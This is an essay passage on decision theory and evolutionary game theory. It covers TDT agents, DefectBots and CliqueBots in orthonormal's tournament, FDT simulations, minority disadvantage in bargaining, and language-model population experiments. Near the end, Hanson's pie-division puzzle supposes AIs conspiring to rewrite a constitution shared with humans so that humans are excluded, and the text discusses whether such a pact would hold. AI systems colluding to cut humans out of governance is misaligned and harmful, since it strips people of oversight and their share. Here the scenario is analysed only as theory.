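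The same commenter also described opponents against which there is no best strategy. Each draws a random number, finds the largest integer in the other program's code, and cooperates if that integer is larger than the random number. Because there is no largest integer, a program can always do slightly better by containing a larger one.

### What exclusion costs the majority

Exclusion makes the majority better off than the minority, but no better off than if everyone cooperated. When A makes up 90% of the population and the types exclude each other, A members average 1.9, compared with 2 under universal cooperation. They get 2 once B has disappeared, but cooperating with B would have given them that from the start. A majority that cares only about its payoffs therefore has no reason to exclude agents willing to cooperate with it.

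If agents care about their descendants, whether a type gains by refusing willing partners depends on whether the population has room to grow. Suppose A starts with 60% of the population. If there is no limit on numbers, A loses by exclusion, because each original member has an average of about 690 living descendants after eleven generations, compared with 2,048 under full cooperation. If the population has a fixed size, so that a type can grow only at the expense of the others, A gains by exclusion, because its share rises above 99% over the same period instead of staying at 60%.

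Smaller types may also be able to outnumber the largest type by cooperating with each other. Suppose A has 40% of the population, and B and C have 30% each. If all three are cliques, A takes over. If B and C can read each other's code and cooperate, as two FairBots would, their members average 1.6, compared with 1.4 for A's members. A is still the largest type, but more agents cooperate with a B or C member than with an A member.

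### The three-player tournament

In orthonormal's puzzle, Omega repeatedly draws three agents at random from a population, wipes their memories and shows each of them the others' source code. Each agent then chooses privately whether to cooperate, which gives each of the other two agents three children, or defect, which gives itself two. The children share their parent's decision theory and replace the parents in the population. Each agent wants as many children of its own as possible, and doesn't care about its grandchildren or other agents of its type.

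The *decision theory paradox answer key*, which orthonormal posted nine days after the puzzle, analyzes a population of TDT agents and DefectBots. All TDT agents in a trio make the same choice, so each can compare the outcomes as follows.

| The other two players | Children if it cooperates | Children if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Two TDT agents | 6 | 2 |
| One TDT agent and one DefectBot | 3 | 2 |
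| Two DefectBots | 0 | 2 |

A TDT agent therefore cooperates whenever at least one of the others is a TDT agent. A DefectBot that meets two TDT agents gets three children from each and two from its own defection, or eight in all. If it meets fewer than two, it gets two children.

The CDT agent in Dai's puzzle gained because none of the ninety-nine LDT agents could identify it. Here the TDT agents know which agent is the DefectBot, but they can't withhold cooperation from it alone because each agent makes a single choice that affects both of the others.

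Let t be the TDT agents' share of a large population. Both of an agent's opponents are TDT agents with probability t², exactly one is with probability 2t(1 − t), and neither is with probability (1 − t)². The average numbers of children are

TDT agent: 6t² + 3 × 2t(1 − t) + 2(1 − t)² = 2 + 2t + 2t²

DefectBot: 8t² + 2(1 − t²) = 2 + 6t².

The TDT agents' lead over DefectBots is 2t(1 − 2t), which is positive while TDT agents are the minority (t < 1/2) and negative once they are the majority, because a DefectBot gains only when it meets two TDT agents together. The population therefore moves towards an even mix from either side.

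In the even mix, every agent has 3.5 children on average, which is 58% of the 6 that each TDT agent would have in a population of only TDT agents. Orthonormal wrote that the TDT agents' rate of reproduction falls to less than 30% of what it would be without DefectBots. This figure is lower because it counts the children of all the TDT agents together. In the even mix, the TDT agents in an average trio leave 5.25 children between them, about 29% of the 18 left by a trio made up only of TDT agents. But the average trio in the mix has only 1.5 TDT agents, so part of the fall comes from there being half as many TDT parents, and the rest comes from each parent having fewer children.

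The even mix depends on the particular payoffs. If a cooperator gives c children to each of the others and a defector gives itself d, with d smaller than c, the TDT agents' share settles at 2(c − d)/(2c − d). In Orthonormal's second example, c = 201 and d = 200, so DefectBots outnumber TDT agents by 100 to 1, and each agent has about 200 children instead of the 402 that TDT agents would have without DefectBots.

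### Why CliqueBots win from any starting share

Orthonormal then adds CliqueBots, which in this game cooperate only if both other players are CliqueBots. To a TDT agent, a CliqueBot is just another defector, so two TDT agents that meet one will cooperate and give it six children. If z is the CliqueBots' share of the population, the averages are

TDT agent: 2 + 2t + 2t²

DefectBot: 2 + 6t²

CliqueBot: 2 + 6t² + 4z².

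A CliqueBot does as well as a DefectBot in every mixed trio, and has six children instead of two when it meets two other CliqueBots. Its lead over a DefectBot is 4z², where z is the CliqueBots' share of the population, so it is ahead at any share above zero. If there are no DefectBots, it leads a TDT agent by at least 0.875 children, whatever the shares of the two types.

When all three types are present, TDT agents can outgrow CliqueBots for a while. For example, with 65% DefectBots, 25% TDT agents and 10% CliqueBots, a TDT agent has about 2.63 children, a CliqueBot 2.42 and a DefectBot 2.38. The answer key describes the region where this happens as tiny, but by these formulas it covers about a fifth of all possible mixes. The TDT agents eventually leave this region because, as they gain on the DefectBots, they approach half the population, where their lead disappears. CliqueBots always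 outgrow DefectBots, and they eventually displace both other types.

CliqueBots win faster when they make up a larger share of the population. When they are 1% of it, each has only 0.0004 more children than a DefectBot, while at 50% each has one more. But they can win without a majority because they refuse to support outsiders, whom the TDT agents also recognise but support anyway.

### Whether the TDT agents lose

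Orthonormal asked why the TDT agents lose in a tournament that looks fair to them. Several commenters answered that they don't lose, because each agent wanted as many children of its own as possible and made the choice that would achieve this. One commenter said that nobody has the right to criticise the agents for failing to maximise their share of the population. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a zero-sum game, and counting the DefectBots' children against the TDT agents treats it as one. Every agent that Omega draws leaves at least two children, so the number of TDT agents keeps growing even when their share is falling towards zero.

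Someone objected that if the TDT agents all became CliqueBots, they would drive out the DefectBots and have far more children in the long run. One commenter replied that their descendants would have more children, which these agents don't care about. Another added that the agents would likewise make more paperclips if they all became paperclip maximisers. The objector accepted the point and said the trick was in switching between direct descendants and all descendants.

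Orthonormal confirmed that this was the intended solution. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a follow-up post from September 2011, admits to "a sleight of hand" in the puzzle. The agents were judged by their long-term success but were assumed to care only about their immediate children. TDT agents that cared about distant descendants would cooperate only when both other players were TDT agents, and would crowd out the DefectBots.

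We can calculate how far ahead they would have to look. Suppose the population is an even mix of TDT agents and DefectBots, and every agent plays once per generation. If the TDT agents keep tolerating DefectBots, each has 3.5 children in every generation. If they exclude the DefectBots, each TDT agent has 2 + 4t² children, where t is the TDT agents' share of the population, and each DefectBot has two. The TDT agents have only 3 children each at first, but their share rises to 60%, then 72%, then 84%, and they have more children on average as it rises.

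| Descendants of one TDT agent | If TDT agents tolerate DefectBots | If TDT agents exclude DefectBots |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 3.5 | 3 |
| Grandchildren | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| Great-grandchildren | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 150 | 203 |

Excluding the DefectBots leaves the TDT agents worse off for three generations than if they tolerated them, and better off in the fourth. If Omega were going to stop after three, they would do better to tolerate the DefectBots. The follow-up post warns that its answer may fail if the agents suspect that the game will end soon, or if they care much less about later generations than earlier ones. It also notes that the puzzle depends on payoffs in children. If Omega handed out something else of value, the DefectBots' winnings would not add to their numbers, and tolerating them would be the best policy in the long run too.

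Once the TDT agents exclude others, orthonormal claims only that they get "at least a fair fight" against CliqueBots, because both types now behave the same way. A member of either type averages 2 plus four times the square of its own type's share, so whichever type starts above one half wins. This is the same threshold as in the two-player game, and it applies again because neither type supports the other.

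The TDT agents may still do better because they can be less strict about whom they cooperate with. A footnote to the follow-up credits a commenter called Jack with an example in which the population also includes CooperateBots. Two TDT agents who meet a CooperateBot can cooperate and have six children each, while two CliqueBots in the same position defect and have five each. In a population of equal numbers of far-sighted TDT agents, CliqueBots and CooperateBots, the TDT agents have about 4.67 children each, the CliqueBots 4.44 and the CooperateBots 2.67. By the time the CooperateBots have almost disappeared, the TDT agents outnumber the CliqueBots and can win the contest between the two.

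### Two objections to the author's answer

A commenter on the answer key argued that the agents were naive as well as short-sighted, because they wanted many children while success in the puzzle depended on their share of the population. If one policy gave their type a majority and another gave it one more child but left it in the minority, the agents would choose the second, which counts as a loss in the puzzle.

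In this tournament, correcting either fault is enough. An agent that looked only one generation ahead but cared about its type's share would exclude DefectBots from the even mix at once, because excluding them raises that share from 50% to 60%, while tolerating them leaves it at 50%. The commenter said that simple variants of the game would require both corrections. On this view, the underlying problem is any difference between what the agents want and what the observer counts as winning.

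Douglas Knight's objection was that the answer key had miscalculated what even short-sighted agents would do. Omega returns each trio's children to the population before drawing the next trio. An agent that has to wait its turn will therefore meet opponents whose numbers depend on how earlier agents of its type have played. If TDT agents tolerate DefectBots, a waiting TDT agent will face more of them. So it can't treat its own trio in isolation, even if it wants nothing but immediate children. (It could if every agent in a generation played before any of the children joined in.)

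Orthonormal conceded this and thought it resembled Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. In both cases an agent's policy affects which situations it ends up in. But this doesn't show that short-sighted TDT agents would exclude DefectBots. Knight made a rough calculation for a population with one defector and thought that agents that valued every child equally would probably still cooperate, though he called one of his assumptions ridiculous.

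Knight also constructed a version in which TDT agents would defect even against one another. A defector always gets one child, while a cooperating trio gets more children the more trios Omega has already drawn. If everyone cooperates, the population grows so fast that some agents never get a turn. A sufficiently cautious agent would rather have one child for certain than take a small risk of having none.

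Another commenter suggested that controlling one's future opponents could have odd results. If the other type were CooperateBots, TDT agents might want as many of them as possible, since a TDT agent does best when it meets two CooperateBots and defects. TDT agents might then farm CooperateBots, or even drive their own type to extinction. The commenter had not checked the example carefully, and orthonormal doubted that agents could both arrange such meetings and exploit them.

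### When agents can misread one another

So far, the agents have recognised one another perfectly. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated a population in which agents sometimes misidentify one another. They play a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. These are Bill and Rose's payoffs tripled, plus one point, so it is the same game.

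The population has 10,000 agents of three types: FDT agents, Cooperators, and Defectors, which represent CDT agents. In each generation, the program pairs the agents at random 100 times. It then copies 1% of them, weighted towards high scores, and removes 1%, weighted towards low scores. It also gives 0.1% of the agents a new type at random, which Topper calls mutation.

Before each game, an agent receives a signal about the other's type, which is right 90% of the time. Topper assumes that two FDT agents that receive the same signal will make the same choice. This assumption builds Unity into the simulation, while how well Recognition works is varied. With these settings, an FDT agent cooperates if the signal identifies the other as FDT and defects otherwise, so it behaves like a CliqueBot that sometimes misidentifies the other agent.

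When the three types were equally common, FDT agents averaged 6.8, Defectors 6.1 and Cooperators 3.1, and FDT went on to dominate the population. It also did well in six runs with random payoffs. But when the recognition signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never benefited from cooperating and spread no faster than Defectors. At about 65%, they eventually took over.

Topper also gave Defectors a starting advantage of nine to one. FDT still came to dominate, though it took longer. Without mutation, the ratio stayed at around nine to one. Topper concludes that FDT agents can invade a CDT population, but CDT agents cannot invade an FDT population. Topper also reports that FDT agents began to cooperate when the two types were about equally common.

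Cooperation starts much earlier under the paper's own formula. Suppose an FDT agent receives an FDT signal that is correct with probability p. If it cooperates, a real FDT agent will do the same 90% of the time, so it expects a payoff of p(0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1) + (1 − p) = 1 + 5.4p. If FDT agents defect on this signal, it expects 4. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 5/9. With three types and errors split equally between the two wrong signals, p reaches 5/9 when FDT agents are about 6.5% of the population. With only two types, every misread Defector looks like an FDT agent, and the figure is about 12%.

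The second figure would explain why FDT agents that started at 10% made no progress without mutation. They were too rare for an FDT signal to be trustworthy, so they defected like everyone else and had no advantage. Random changes of type could lift them over the threshold, after which cooperation increased their share. Neither figure is close to one half, so Topper's statement about equal numbers seems to be wrong.

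The clique needs a minimum share to grow only because its members sometimes mistake outsiders for members. With perfect recognition, a CliqueBot among DefectBots averages 1 + a while they get 1, so its type grows from any share. With mistakes, a small clique loses more by cooperating with outsiders than it gains from the few members it meets. Even then, it needs far less than a majority, because DefectBots gain nothing from one another. A rival clique would be much harder to displace, because its members also gain from meeting each other.

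Topper claims that FDT can never do worse than CDT in this environment, because it cooperates only when cooperating raises its expected payoff. That argument doesn't work in general. The TDT agents in the three-player tournament also cooperate only when doing so gives them more children, and they end up level with DefectBots, which gain from the same cooperation.

The paper acknowledges that its FDT agents are crude. They act alike when they receive the same signal, whereas they should act alike whenever they have the same beliefs. Even if everyone in the population is an FDT agent and knows that the others are too, an agent that receives a wrong signal still defects, so the population would average 6.7 per game instead of 7.

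Topper also simulated two games in which agents couldn't exclude anyone. In a version of Newcomb's Problem, each agent faced a predictor instead of another agent, so its payoff didn't depend on how common its type was. FDT took over quickly, even when the population started with only CDT agents. In the other game, agents tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. FDT and CDT settled at about 78% and 22% of the population, whether CDT started with a third of it or with 80%. None of the simulations includes a second type that cooperates only with itself, which is the case where the starting majority decides which type wins.

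## How learning can disadvantage a minority

CliqueBots never change how they treat outsiders, but many agents adjust to the partners they meet. If they adjust by trial and error, a minority may come to accept less than half of what there is to share, even though nobody excludes or threatens anyone. Bruner (2019) calls this the cultural Red King effect in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*. The two groups in his model have the same preferences and abilities and differ only in size.

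The name comes from the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann, who described the Red King effect in 2003. When two species benefit from each other, the one that evolves more slowly sometimes gets more of the benefit. This is the opposite of the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that fast-evolving species have an advantage over slow ones. That hypothesis is named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares the slower species to a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window and can no longer swerve, so the other driver swerves instead.

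### The Nash demand game

In the Nash demand game, two players each demand part of a pie without knowing the other's demand. If the pie is large enough for both demands, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) uses a pie of 10 and allows demands of 3, 5 and 7. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is Bill's payoff.

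| | Rose asks for 3 | Rose asks for 5 | Rose asks for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill asks for 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Bill asks for 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Bill asks for 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has three equilibria in which both players make a definite demand: 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 7 and 3. In each, the demands use up the pie exactly, so a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would get less. In evolutionary models, the equal split is the most likely of the three.

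An unequal split can become a convention when agents can see which group a partner belongs to. *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) describes an earlier model by Axtell, Epstein and Young, in which agents carry a red or blue tag and remember what partners of each colour have demanded. In some runs, one colour always makes the high demand and the other the low one.

Bill and Rose's Prisoner's Dilemma is not a game of this kind, and agents that learned it by trial and error in one-shot encounters would learn to defect. But when Bill and Rose choose programs instead of acts, they have many possible equilibria. Like players of the demand game, they both want an agreement but disagree about which one.

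### Why the faster learner asks for less

Suppose the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6, and at first everyone picks one at random when meeting the other type. Asking for 4 always succeeds. Asking for 5 succeeds two times in three and yields 3.33 on average, while asking for 6 succeeds one time in three and yields 2 on average. Agents of both types therefore learn to ask for 4.

The minority learns this sooner. If the majority has 90% of the population, Rose, who is in the minority, has nine cross-type encounters for every one of Bill's. The minority will have moved to demanding 4 while the majority's demands are still almost random.

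By the time Bill has learned much about the minority, more of its members are asking for 4. Asking for 6 succeeds against all of them. Once more than about 71% of the minority ask for 4, with the rest evenly divided between 5 and 6, Bill does best to ask for 6. When the whole majority asks for 6, Rose can't get more than 4, because any larger demand gets her nothing. If the two types were the same size, they would move towards 4 at the same pace, and either might be the first to start asking for 6.

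This process needs Recognition, because agents have to learn separately about each type. It doesn't need Unity or a threat, because each agent just does what has worked for it and takes the other side's demands as given.

The population shares cancelled out under the Nash bargaining solution, but they matter here because Bill rarely meets the other type and so learns his best choice more slowly.

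### How often the minority loses out

Bruner models learning with the replicator dynamic, a standard equation for evolution and the imitation of successful group members. At each step, the equation multiplies the share of a group that uses a strategy by that strategy's average payoff and divides the result by the group's average payoff. There are nine strategies, each consisting of one demand for partners of one's own type and another for outsiders.

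If demands start out evenly spread and the majority has 90% of the population, then after one step of this equation the share of agents who ask outsiders for 4 rises from 33% to 42% in the minority, but only to 34% in the majority.

Bruner ran the model from many random starting points, with demands of 4, 5 and 6. When the groups were the same size, nearly 60% of runs ended in an equal split, and the rest were divided evenly between the two unequal conventions. When the minority was 1% of the population, it ended up with 4 in about 62% of runs and with 6 in less than 7%.

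A short calculation comes close to these figures. A majority of 99% hardly responds to the minority, so we can treat the majority's demands as fixed. The minority will then settle on the best reply to whatever mix of demands the majority started with. If the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6 and all starting mixes are equally likely, the best reply is 4 in 62% of cases, 5 in 30% and 6 in 8%. The table gives the percentages for other low and high demands.

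| Low and high demand | Minority settles on the low demand | on half | on the high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 3% | 53% | 43% |
| 2 and 8 | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| 3 and 7 | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 4 and 6 | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 80% | 17% | 2% |

Learning faster is a disadvantage only when the low demand is not much below half. If the low demand is 1 or 2, it yields so little that fast learners more often find that a high demand gets them more. The minority then benefits from learning faster, which is the cultural Red Queen effect.

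O'Connor found the same reversal with a very different model. Her populations have 10, 20 or 100 agents, and the larger type makes up 50% to 90% of each. Each agent remembers the last few demands it has met from each type (between 2 and 20) and makes whichever demand would do best against them. With 18 majority members, two minority members and a memory of ten demands from each type, Rose, who is in the minority, needs about 11 games to fill her memory of the other type, while Bill, who is in the majority, needs 95.

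When the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, a larger majority was more likely to end up with the high demand in every setting O'Connor tried. The effect was strongest at 4.5, where the majority was almost certain to get the larger part for some population shares. When the low demand was 1 or 2, the minority gained instead, but the effect was smaller because most populations settled on an equal split. Results were similar when agents sometimes made random mistakes.

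### What strengthens or reverses the effect

Caution helps the majority here too, though for a different reason than under the Nash solution. O'Connor made some of her agents risk-averse by giving them a utility function that rises more and more slowly, 3 ln(x + 1) for a payoff of x. Suppose the demands are 2, 5 and 8 and partners choose among them at random. Asking for 8 then yields 2.67 on average, and asking for 2 yields 2, so a risk-neutral agent does better by asking for 8. For a risk-averse agent, asking for 8 has an expected utility of 2.2, and asking for 2 has a utility of 3.3. In O'Connor's simulations, this risk aversion turned the minority's advantage at these demands into a disadvantage.

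The same thing happened when agents could ask for any whole number from 1 to 9. Without risk aversion, the minority did slightly better as the majority grew. O'Connor attributes this to high demands doing better early on when agents have many demands to choose from. If partners' demands are evenly spread, asking for 6 gives the same average payoff as asking for 4, which may be why the advantage was so small. With risk aversion, the best demand against evenly spread partners falls from 5 to 3, and the majority gained.

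In another version, agents were suspicious of strangers. An agent that had never met the other type would, with some probability, make the high demand at the first meeting, then learn from experience. With a 90% majority and demands of 3, 5 and 7, raising this probability increased the majority's chance of ending up with 7 from 20% to about 85%. Both types were equally suspicious, but the minority met suspicious strangers more often and so learned sooner to ask for little. A convention that favours the majority works in the same way when some agents bring it from elsewhere, because the minority adapts to it before the majority has time to unlearn it.

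The advantage comes from adapting slowly, and a group's size is only one reason it might do so. O'Connor cites a theorem by the economist Peyton Young, who studied groups whose members remember different amounts of past bargaining. The group with shorter memories gets less, because its members change their demands after a few unusual encounters. As the possible demands become finer, the split approaches a weighted version of the Nash solution, in which the weights depend on memory length. If one group remembers twice as much, and so has twice the weight, it gets two thirds of the pie. The shares cancelled earlier only because both sides' gains had equal weight, and a difference in memory is one way for learning to make the weights unequal.

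High stakes can also make a party learn quickly. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models how scientists share credit for joint papers. It finds that senior researchers who are expected to contribute more have more to lose if a collaboration fails, so they adapt faster and settle for an arrangement in which they may lose first authorship.

Bruner also tested the best-response dynamic, under which a fixed proportion of each group switches to its best reply at every step. The cultural Red King effect disappeared because the two groups adjusted equally fast. Bruner points out in a note that the effect would return if the same number of agents switched in each group, because that number would be a larger proportion of the minority. O'Connor's agents also choose best replies, but the effect still occurs in her model because minority members gather memories of the other type faster.

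Mixing less with outsiders doesn't remove the disadvantage. In Bruner's example, the minority is 20% of the population. When agents meet their own type somewhat more often than by chance, the share of cross-type encounters falls from 80% to 64% for a minority member and from 20% to 16% for a majority member. So the minority still learns four times as fast, though it suffers the bad terms less often.

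Errors in identifying a partner's group, however, can protect the minority. When the minority was a quarter of the population, it was disadvantaged only if agents identified a partner's group correctly more than 95% of the time. At lower accuracy, an equal split became overwhelmingly likely. In his dissertation, *Diversity and Cooperation*, Bruner also considers agents that can send a changeable signal alongside the fixed one that marks their group. They tend to respond to the changeable signal instead, and cooperation is high.

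The outcome also depends on the game. Bruner considers two groups who want to meet but disagree about where. The minority prefers the coffeehouse and the majority the teahouse, but both groups would rather meet at either place than not meet. When the minority was 5% of the population, both groups ended up at the coffeehouse in over 64% of runs. If people value meeting at their favourite place twice as much as meeting at the other, a minority member does best to choose the coffeehouse whenever more than a third of the majority go there. This is true of two-thirds of random starting mixes.

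In Chicken, the outcome depends on how bad a crash is. Suppose a driver gets 2 for going straight while the other swerves, 0 for swerving while the other goes straight, 1 if both swerve, and loses c in a crash. Against drivers who go straight half the time, swerving yields 0.5 on average and going straight yields 1 − c/2. A minority that learns quickly will therefore start by going straight if c is less than 1, which favours the minority, and by swerving if c is more than 1, which favours the majority.

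All of these are encounters between two agents. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013) reports that the Red King effect between species becomes much more complex with more players in each encounter, and that changing the number of players can either strengthen or counteract it.

### A test with human players

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, looked for the effect in people bargaining for money. They ran 14 sessions, ten online and four in a laboratory, with eight participants each (112 in total). In each session, six participants formed the majority and two the minority, and the groups stayed the same for 100 rounds.

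Participants met only members of the other group, so the two minority members played in every round and each majority member played in about 33 rounds. No participant knew that there were groups. Participants could choose only 4 or 6 out of 10. The researchers left out 5 because people in laboratories tend to choose a fair split when they can. Everyone received $7, plus their average payoff from five randomly chosen rounds.

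In the first 20 rounds, the two groups made the low demand about equally often. In the last 20, minority members made it 69% of the time and majority members 50%. The minority made it more often in nine of the 14 sessions. The gap was larger than 25 percentage points in seven of those nine, and in only one session did the majority make the low demand more often by that much.

These results fit the theory, but the evidence is weak. The final difference of 19 percentage points has a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 25. The gap's growth from the first 20 rounds to the last 20 has a p-value of 0.027. Judging by the reported variances, both p-values are one-sided, counting only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.08 and 0.05. Mohseni and colleagues call the main result suggestive rather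 than conclusive, because an experiment of this size had only a 58% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they found.

People also behaved less uniformly than simulated agents. Some never changed their demand, even when it cost them money, and many majority members kept asking for 4 after the minority had clearly settled on 4 as well. Since nobody could ask for 5, the experiment doesn't show how often a minority would have ended up with an unequal convention if it could have insisted on an equal one. It does isolate the mechanism, however, because the participants could not have been reacting to group size and differed only in how much practice they had.

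### Populations of language models

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on groups of large language models, though mostly on conventions that leave nothing to bargain over. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), randomly paired models each chose a word from a short list. A pair received a reward for choosing the same word and a penalty for choosing different ones. Whole populations came to agree on one word without central direction. A small committed minority, whose members always chose a different word, could then overturn the convention.

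In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) dispute what this shows. They think the models' behaviour could equally well come from material in the training data. They also point out that the game's rules push pairs towards agreement, since two agents that match discard every other word. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery and colleagues (2025) answer that this rule is a standard part of the game, which researchers have also used with people and with simple simulated agents.

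Even if Ashery and colleagues are right, an agent in their game has no reason to care which word wins, so neither side can get better terms. The committed minority is still of interest because its members changed everyone else's behaviour by refusing to learn from it, which is how the majority wins in Bruner's model. A small group can also have this advantage if something other than its size keeps it from adapting.

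The experiments in *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) come closer to bargaining between unequal groups. Language models negotiated over a single number for six rounds, with one side arguing for a higher number and the other for a lower one. The sides were sometimes split five against three or six against two. Models on the smaller side were more likely to abandon their role and argue against their own group's interest. But all the models negotiated together and read one another's arguments, so the smaller side may have given way because it read more arguments against its position. Before extra training, however, the models arguing for a lower number abandoned their role less often when they were outnumbered, and some majority members also changed sides.

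*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) is relevant to the suspicion of strangers that made O'Connor's effect stronger. Eight models in two arbitrarily named groups divided points between members over ten rounds. The models favoured their own group, and the paper attributes this mainly to conformity. They copied the behaviour they had observed and extended it to strangers with the same label, unless they could track a stranger's individual reputation. If that is right, a bias between groups of models could develop from a few early encounters, and better memory for individuals would weaken it.

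*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) varies the size of the whole population, not the balance between two types, and every agent in a population uses the same underlying model. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that simulations of this kind are still unreliable because language models behave inconsistently in them. None of these experiments has two types of unequal size divide a pie in pairs, so the cultural Red King effect remains untested in language models.

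### Agents that reason about what to demand

An LDT agent doesn't have to find its policy by trial and error. In the original worry, agents meet once and can read each other's code, so Rose can see what Bill will demand as soon as they meet, and he can see her policy just as quickly, so neither learns faster. If an organiser also wiped their memories, O'Connor's agents would have nothing to learn from and would keep choosing at random. Selection could still favour some programs over others from one generation to the next, as it does in Bruner's model, but the surviving demands would then result from selection rather than anything the agents had worked out.

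LDT agents in a repeated game could learn from experience, but they would also consider what their behaviour teaches the other side. Suppose 18 majority members learn as O'Connor's agents do, the demands are 4, 5 and 6, and the two minority members are LDT agents of the same type. Rose, one of the two, knows that the other will follow whatever policy she chooses. If both always ask for 5, a majority member will choose its demand at random the first time it meets one of them, and will ask for 5 every time after that.

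Each of the two minority members loses at first under this policy. It has nine of these first meetings on average and gets 3.33 in each, instead of the 4 it could have had by asking for less, for a total loss of 6. Every later meeting yields 5 instead of 4, so the gains make up for the loss after 15 cross-type encounters. A minority that looked more than 21 encounters ahead would do even better by asking for 6, because the majority would learn to ask for 4.

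A lone minority member in a larger group might not be able to change the majority's demands by holding out for 5. If everyone else in the minority asks for 4, majority members do best to ask for 6 until more than a sixth of the minority asks for 5. An agent that treats the others' choices as independent of its own has little reason to hold out, since it would mostly get nothing. Unity therefore helps the minority here, because either all its members hold out or none does.

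The majority could also plan ahead and insist on 6 from a minority that learns. If both types plan ahead, each wants the other to adapt, so they face the commitment race again. The learning models are no reason to expect the larger type to win that race. The larger type has an advantage in those models only because its members adapt slowly without meaning to, and an agent of either type that can choose its policy can choose to adapt just as slowly.

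Some reasoning agents might nevertheless adjust gradually. Kosoy's haggling agents, for example, can get better terms by lowering their demands more slowly than the other side. If they lowered their demands only when they met the other type, members of the majority would do so more slowly, in proportion to how rarely they meet the minority. In the simplified version with Bill and Rose, a majority of two thirds would lower its demands half as fast as the minority and win the terms at q = 1/4. A majority of more than 80% would lower them less than a quarter as fast, which is too slow for any agreement, so both types would end up defecting.

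Learning may also affect LDT agents before they begin to reason. Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair offers doesn't define what is fair, so an agent has to get its idea of a fair share elsewhere. If a type had acquired that idea in a population where it was outnumbered, it might regard 4 out of 10 as fair and accept it every time. Even an exact rule for punishing unfair offers, correctly followed, would not protect it, because the offer would be fair by its own standard.

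## When the whole population bargains at once

When two agents bargain, each needs the other's agreement, no matter how many allies either has elsewhere. Numbers could matter more if a single decision bound everyone, because the majority would have more agents taking part. How much this helps the majority depends on the decision rule.

### Ten agents and a pie

In 2009, Yudkowsky described a puzzle that the economist Robin Hanson had put to him. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each and leave the other four with nothing. Two of the six then offer those four an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves. All six gain, so the new division wins. But the other four now have nothing, and two of the agents with an eighth can join them and vote for a sixth each. All six gain again, and the cycle can repeat.

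No division of the pie is stable, because any six agents who together hold less than the whole pie can vote themselves the rest and all gain. A stable division would have to give every group of six the whole pie. But each agent belongs to only 60% of the possible groups of six, so these groups hold 60% of the pie on average. As a commenter pointed out, this is what cooperative game theory calls a game with an empty core. The core is the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on for all its members.

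The same thing happens with only three agents. Suppose A and B agree to take 50 each. C offers B 55 and keeps 45. A then offers C 50 and keeps 50, B offers A 55 and keeps 45, and C can repeat its first offer. One commenter thought these agents would keep making new offers forever if they lost nothing by bargaining and had no time limit. If someone might stop them at any moment, the commenter expected an equal split. Each agent averages between about 32 and 35 over one full cycle, so none has much reason to disturb an equal split.

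Hanson used the puzzle to argue that a constitution shared by humans and AIs would be safe. If the AIs conspired to rewrite it and exclude the humans, some other pact would beat theirs, and another would beat that one, so the original constitution would stay in place. Yudkowsky didn't intend to rely on this argument. He wanted a formal theory of what ideal agents would do in such cases, and expected it to show that they would abandon the old constitution.

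### Six votes that move together

The puzzle changes if six of the ten agents belong to one type. (The calculations from here on are original unless attributed.) Each of the six still wants pie only for itself. The first coalition broke up because two members left while four stayed. These six can't split that way because their decisions are linked, so if two decide to leave, all six do. Their six votes are enough to keep the whole pie from the other four agents.

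Suppose the four outsiders pick two of the six at random and offer them a quarter each. The two would gain by accepting, since each now has a sixth. But if the type's policy is to accept such offers, each member gets a quarter one time in three and nothing otherwise. Its average share is then a twelfth, half of what it gets if everyone refuses.

The outsiders can't solve this by offering more. Even if they asked for only a hundredth of the pie in total, the majority's average would fall slightly below a sixth, because anything the outsiders get comes out of the majority's share.

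This argument works only if the members choose a policy as if they didn't know whom the outsiders would pick, as updateless agents do. An agent that takes into account that it has been picked may reason differently, because its situation now differs from that of the four who weren't picked. It may see its choice as linked only to that of the other agent with an offer, in which case both accept. So agents that are all of the same type when the vote begins may stop acting together once outsiders make offers to particular members.

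The six may also disagree about who gets what. If they are alike in every relevant way, the obvious division is a sixth each. But if one of them baked the pie and thinks it deserves a quarter, they also have to bargain among themselves, and their shared decision theory doesn't solve that problem. The table shows what happens if such a disagreement breaks the link between some members and the rest.

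| Agents that still act together | If all the others act separately | If all the others act together |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The six keep everything | The six keep everything |
| 5 | The five keep everything | Any division of the whole pie is stable |
| 4 | No division is stable | The other six keep everything |

Five linked agents can't win a vote alone, but the other five can't win without them. The linked agents need just one more vote, and if the others act separately, they will underbid one another until one of them accepts almost nothing for its vote. The majority can therefore lose one member without much harm, provided that the outsiders don't unite, but if it loses two, the bidding starts again.

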